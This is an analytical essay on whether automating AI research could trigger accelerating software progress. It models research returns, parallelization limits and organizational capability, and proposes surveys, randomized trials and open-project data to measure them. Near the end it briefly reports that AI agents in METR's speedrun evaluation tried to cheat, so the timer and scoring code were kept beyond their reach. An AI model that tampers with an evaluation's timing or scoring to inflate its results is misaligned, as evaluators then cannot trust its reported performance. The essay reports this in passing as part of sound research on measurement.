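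Chan and colleagues start from the same premise but draw a more optimistic conclusion about r. They argue that if even a huge number of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, a more capable AI system is worth more than its efficiency gain suggests, so research labor grows faster than A. In the illustration, suppose each doubling of A is worth m doublings of labor instead of one. With O frozen, progress accelerates if amλ is larger than β, which requires m to be above 1.29. Each doubling of software efficiency would then have to make the AI workforce more than about 2.4 times as effective, instead of twice.

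The two conclusions are compatible. Tadepalli's applies while AI still can't do some of the work, and adding copies doesn't help with that work. Chan and colleagues' argument is about full automation, when every improvement in ability applies to the whole workforce. But Tadepalli's model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, because it would treat an AI system that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task.

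### How many researchers can work at once?

Even equally able researchers can't always share the work. Trammell compares research with ordinary production, where a factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output by repeating the same process. Two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them, so a second team helps only if the work can be split into different useful parts.

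The Jones law allows for some duplication through λ, but it implies that enough researchers could achieve any pace of progress. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next one. Better simulators might allow more of these steps to happen at once, but developing the simulators is itself research.

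Trammell therefore adds a second input, parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets more researchers divide their work, coordinate and combine the results. Anthropic's system for running teams of agents is one example. Effective research input is set by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them.

This assumption is harsher than the one behind the earlier table. There, multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand while holding O fixed still raised the pace 63-fold, because the Cobb–Douglas formula lets labor partly substitute for organization. If a laboratory has already reached Trammell's limit, extra researchers add nothing until the limit rises. With the same β of 0.773, each doubling of A would then take 71% longer than the last.

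The outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises. Trammell distinguishes several possibilities, which are easy to translate into the numbers used here:

- If the number of researchers a laboratory can use at once at least doubles with each doubling of A, the standard result holds.
- If it rises by between 71% and 100%, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If it rises by exactly 71%, growth is exponential, though it may be faster than it was before automation.

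Below 71%, progress slows. Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these is right and says researchers have barely studied the question. He expects automation to produce a large jump in the number of researchers that can work together, because AI copies are easier to coordinate than people. But that number would still have a limit, which a workforce that kept doubling would eventually reach.

In Trammell's view, historical estimates can still help rule out an explosion. If software efficiency has grown more slowly than research input, automation with fixed compute won't lead to an explosion in this model. If it has grown faster, so that r is above 1, the answer also depends on parallelization. Trammell thinks a shortage of research input was usually a tighter constraint in the past than the limit on parallelization. Historical data would therefore contain little information about that limit,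 because human laboratories rarely reached it.

### Early and late in the transition

Returns measured in human laboratories may be better evidence about the start of an AI takeover of research than about its later stages. In the comments on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, one participant agrees that AI workflows may eventually become so different that human returns are very weak evidence about them. But the participant expects early AI researchers to resemble a large human workforce, especially while people still manage them. If returns are too low for acceleration to begin under those conditions, a takeoff becomes less likely overall.

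Another participant disagrees, arguing that a takeoff probably depends on some mental ability that people can hardly expand but AI systems could. AI systems might learn to produce good designs from far fewer experiments, or quickly develop theory that would take people a thousand years. Data from before AI had this ability would be no more useful for predicting a takeoff than data from before COVID-19 would be for predicting how fast the virus would spread. This view is very hard to test because, as the participant acknowledges, when one generation of AI fails to start a takeoff, the next one still might.

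The argument about the early phase is more useful to a forecaster, but it doesn't justify using the headcount-fitted return. Early AI researchers would inherit a human laboratory's code, records and managers, which is a reason to keep its exponents. But their number would rise far more abruptly than any company has ever hired, so O would have the least time to catch up. With the weights used here, the labor-only return of 0.78 best describes those first weeks. The headcount-fitted return of 1.29 becomes relevant only if AI staff manage to rebuild the organization around themselves.

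## What measurements could separate people, compute and organization?

Randomized trials inside a laboratory could separate the effects of people and compute within a few months. The main published proposals don't cover organizational capability (O), but several would with small additions. Trials with teams of AI agents could also show whether AI staff can build organizational capability.

### Asking research managers

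The cheapest proposal is a survey. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose a manager answers 1.25, 1.4 and 1.75 times as much. With research input L^a K^c and a + c = 1, the Jones law turns these answers into exponents:

- researchers: aλ = log₂ 1.25 = 0.32
- compute: cλ = log₂ 1.4 = 0.49
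- both: λ = log₂ 1.75 = 0.81

Labor's elasticity a is then 0.32/0.81, or 0.40. With the OpenAI growth rates used earlier, this gives an all-input return of 0.98 and a labor-only return of 0.39.

These answers fit the Cobb–Douglas form exactly, because 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75. If the manager had answered 2 to the last question, the elasticity of substitution would be about 0.46 instead of 1, low enough for fixed compute to cap research. The survey would therefore depend on managers telling a 75% gain from a 100% gain in a situation most of them have never seen.

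The survey also needs a question about tools and infrastructure. Asking about tools that are "twice as good" wouldn't work, because tools have no natural unit. It would be easier to ask how much slower today's researchers would be, with today's compute, if they had to go back to the tools, code and records of two years ago. If the answer is 25% slower, O has been adding −ln(0.75)/2, or 0.144 log points a year, to the pace of research. This number is bλg_O, the weight of O multiplied by its growth rate, and the correction needs only that product:

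headcount-fitted return / labor-only return = 1 + (cλg_K + bλg_O) / (aλg_L)

With the answers above, the ratio is 3.83, so OpenAI's headcount-fitted return of 1.29 becomes a labor-only return of 0.34. Without the question about tools, the labor-only return would be 0.39. Managers would have to exclude AI agents from "tools", since agents count as labor here.

The wording of survey questions matters. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 48 founders and managers, about their gains from AI. The survey focused on how much more value they created rather than how much faster they worked, because the two can differ. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand but wasn't worth a week of work. Managers asked about progress would similarly need a definition of it, such as the number of months until the next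 halving of training compute.

The questions would also need a time limit. A manager who imagines having twice the researchers for three years may assume that some of them would build better infrastructure, so the answer would include growth in O. Asking about both three months and three years would help separate the immediate gain from the later one. Starting from a real project might also help. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers how much faster one of their past capabilities projects would have gone with abundant AI labor.

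### Randomized budgets

Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments, and suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring the resulting software innovation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues would also randomize labor, though they note that this is expensive. In the simplest version, a laboratory would randomly assign its teams to four groups: normal budgets, twice the staff, twice the compute, and twice both. Random assignment avoids a problem with historical data, where promising projects attract more people and more chips.

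But research results vary a lot because of luck. Suppose the standard deviation of a team's progress is 0.5 log points, so that a moderately lucky team makes about 1.65 times as much progress as a typical one. The laboratory would then need about 160 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% gain from doubling staff. It would need about 1,800 teams to tell whether doubling both inputs gives 1.75 or 2 times the progress.

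A short trial inside one company measures the return with organization, O, held fixed. Every team uses the same code base, experiment scheduler and records, and works under the same senior managers, so these cancel out when the company compares groups. O might improve a little over three months, but it would improve for all the groups. The trial measures aλ, and dividing this by an estimate of β from elsewhere gives the labor-only return.

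The same feature prevents the trial from measuring the long-run return. If a team with extra staff builds a better debugging tool, the rest of the company will soon use it, so the comparison won't show its benefit. Much of the benefit would also arrive after the trial ended. The trial could also overstate the return, because doubling the staff of a few teams might work well even if doubling the whole company's staff would overload its shared systems.

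A company could randomize some parts of O directly. For example, it could give a new experiment scheduler to a random half of its teams three months before the rest. This would measure the value of one tool, not of the whole organization. Laboratories often introduce tools gradually anyway, so choosing the first teams by lottery would add little work. Records and coordination between teams would be harder to withhold from half of the staff.

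Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues suggest AI labor as a cheaper substitute for human labor in such experiments. A laboratory can give one team ten agents and another twenty without hiring anyone. Because agents are much better at some research tasks than at others, the substitution makes the results less informative about human researchers, but more informative about a laboratory staffed by AI.

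### Records from several companies

Only records covering several years can show how O grew in real laboratories. The closest existing data are Whitfill and Wu's 27 annual observations on four companies. The staff counts don't separate researchers from product and operations staff, so Whitfill and Wu had to assume that the ratio of researchers to other staff stayed constant. A better dataset would record staff by role, compute by use, and spending on internal tools, including the salaries of the engineers who build them.

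Economists usually analyze such data with company fixed effects, a separate constant for each company:

log(pace) = company constant + aλ log L + cλ log K + bλ log O − β log A

The constants absorb lasting differences in O between laboratories, but not growth in O. Without a measure of O, the coefficient on staff would still include part of the effect of that growth.

Adding a constant for each year removes growth that all the companies share, such as improvements in open-source libraries. But it also removes the shared growth in staff and compute, which is most of the growth in those inputs. With 27 observations, four company constants and ten year constants would leave 13 degrees of freedom for estimating all of the exponents.

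Earlier staff numbers could stand in for O if employees build it gradually. Suppose two laboratories have the same staff and compute today, but one hired its engineers two years before the other. If the laboratory that hired earlier now makes faster progress, its engineers may have built better tools. Or they may have needed two years to learn the job, or their early experiments may only now be producing results. Records of spending on tools would help separate these explanations. But when staff grows steadily, past and present staff numbers rise together, so an analyst would need interruptions, such as a hiring freeze or a late delivery of chips, to distinguish their effects.

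Companies also learn from each other. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas can reach laboratories that have less compute when researchers gossip, change jobs, or reconstruct a rival's methods from public information. A small laboratory that copies well would appear to have very productive staff.

Much of the data already exists. Personnel departments record staff by role, and companies track compute closely, although they regard its allocation as highly sensitive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and rates how feasible and sensitive each would be. None of them directly measures the quality of tools or management, but headcount by team would at least show how many people work on infrastructure. The paper's proposed time-tracking software could show how long other researchers spend on infrastructure.

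Because the data are sensitive, the paper suggests reporting them confidentially to governments, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. An aggregate could improve estimates of the all-input return, but it would remove the differences between companies that this design depends on, so a government or auditor would need to see each company's figures. Chan and colleagues, in the paper that projected a tenfold speed-up in 17 months, want policymakers to consider mandatory reporting to governments and auditors. The spending data they ask for would divide R&D budgets among people, experimental compute and compute for AI labor, so engineers who build tools would still be counted under people.

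### Open projects

Anyone can study an open project without a company's permission. Stockfish, whose daily test counts gave an r of 0.83, is one example. Another is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 90 seconds in March 2026. Because the hardware never changes, the record times measure software progress unusually well.

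The input is less clear. In an April note, METR (2026) classified the contest's first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. Dividing the total gain by contestants' hours would therefore credit the contestants with a lot of other people's research.

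In July, METR (2026) used the contest to compare people with AI agents. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human researchers make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the researchers only on budgets smaller than this.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants, who had worked about 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%. METR also used an AI model to estimate the work behind every record, and settled on about 16 hours, or $2,500, per 1% improvement. It then ran six AI models starting from the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

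The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the timings. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of it. The model's horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. It would be $120 if people needed $1,000 per 1% improvement, or $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

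The human data bear more directly on r. The effort needed for a 1% improvement barely changed while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, this means that β is about zero and r has no upper limit. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the interviews suggest another explanation. The contestants said that good ideas had become scarcer but their own tools and intuition had improved, and the two effects roughly canceled out. If better tools and intuition made an hour of work 41% more productive while the software doubled in speed, β would be 0.5. Growth in something like O may therefore have hidden that ideas were getting harder to find.

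The recorded hours also leave out shared thinking. METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for the whole contest excludes the around 500 hours that one contestant spent over a year considering ideas and discussing them with others.

The speedrun has little of a frontier laboratory's organization. It has a maintainer, a public code base and a community that exchanges ideas, but no payroll and no managers dividing a large cluster among competing projects. Contestants often worked on a single chip, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck, not compute. Some of their results do transfer to large models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, for example, were trained with Muon, a method invented for the contest. But a return measured in the speedrun would be weak evidence about the weight of O in a company where testing an idea can take months and thousands of chips.

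### Which designs would tell most about AI staff?

The table ranks the designs by what they could show about a laboratory staffed by AI, starting with the most useful.

| Design | What it would measure | Main source of confusion | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent teams that keep or lose what they build | Whether AI staff can build useful O | Small problems may differ from frontier training | Laboratories, or outside evaluators with enough compute |
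| Random budgets and tools for human teams | Weights of people, compute and particular tools | Teams share what they build | Laboratories |
| Survey of managers | Rough weights, and the past effect of O | Managers have to guess | Outside researchers, if companies cooperate |
| Records from several companies | How O grew alongside staff | Inputs rise together and ideas spread | Governments or auditors with confidential access |
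| Open projects | How quickly ideas get harder to find | Unrecorded work and outside ideas | Anyone |

The top design combines the AI labor trials with the question about O, though nobody has proposed it in this form. A laboratory would give some agent teams twice as many agents as others. Half of the teams of each size would keep their code, notes and tools from one problem to the next, while the other half would start each problem from the same saved copy. Doubling the agents would show the effect of labor alone in the teams that start over, and the combined effect of labor and what the extra agents have built in the teams that keep their work.

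With the illustrative weights used earlier (0.6 for labor and 0.4 for O), doubling the agents would make the first group 1.52 times as fast. The second group would eventually become twice as fast if agents can build every part of O. In that example, progress would accelerate only if the speedup from doubling the agents were above 1.71. If chance affects results as much as it did in the human trials, distinguishing 1.52 from 2 would take about 410 runs. At $10,000 each, the most METR spent on a run, that is about $4 million, roughly the cost of a year of AI use by seven OpenAI researchers at the median rate.

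When METR started agents from a 2024 record, some appeared to remember later improvements from their training data, so the problems in a comparison of teams would have to be new. Each comparison would need a new problem anyway, because a larger team uses up the easy ideas on an old one sooner. METR's agents also tried to cheat, so it had to keep the timer and the scoring code where they couldn't edit them.

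The trial could also show whether extra agents stop helping once a team is too large to coordinate, the limit that Trammell describes. It would tell us much less about judgements that only a full-scale training run can test. A laboratory would have to let its agents choose the improvements for its next large model to study those.
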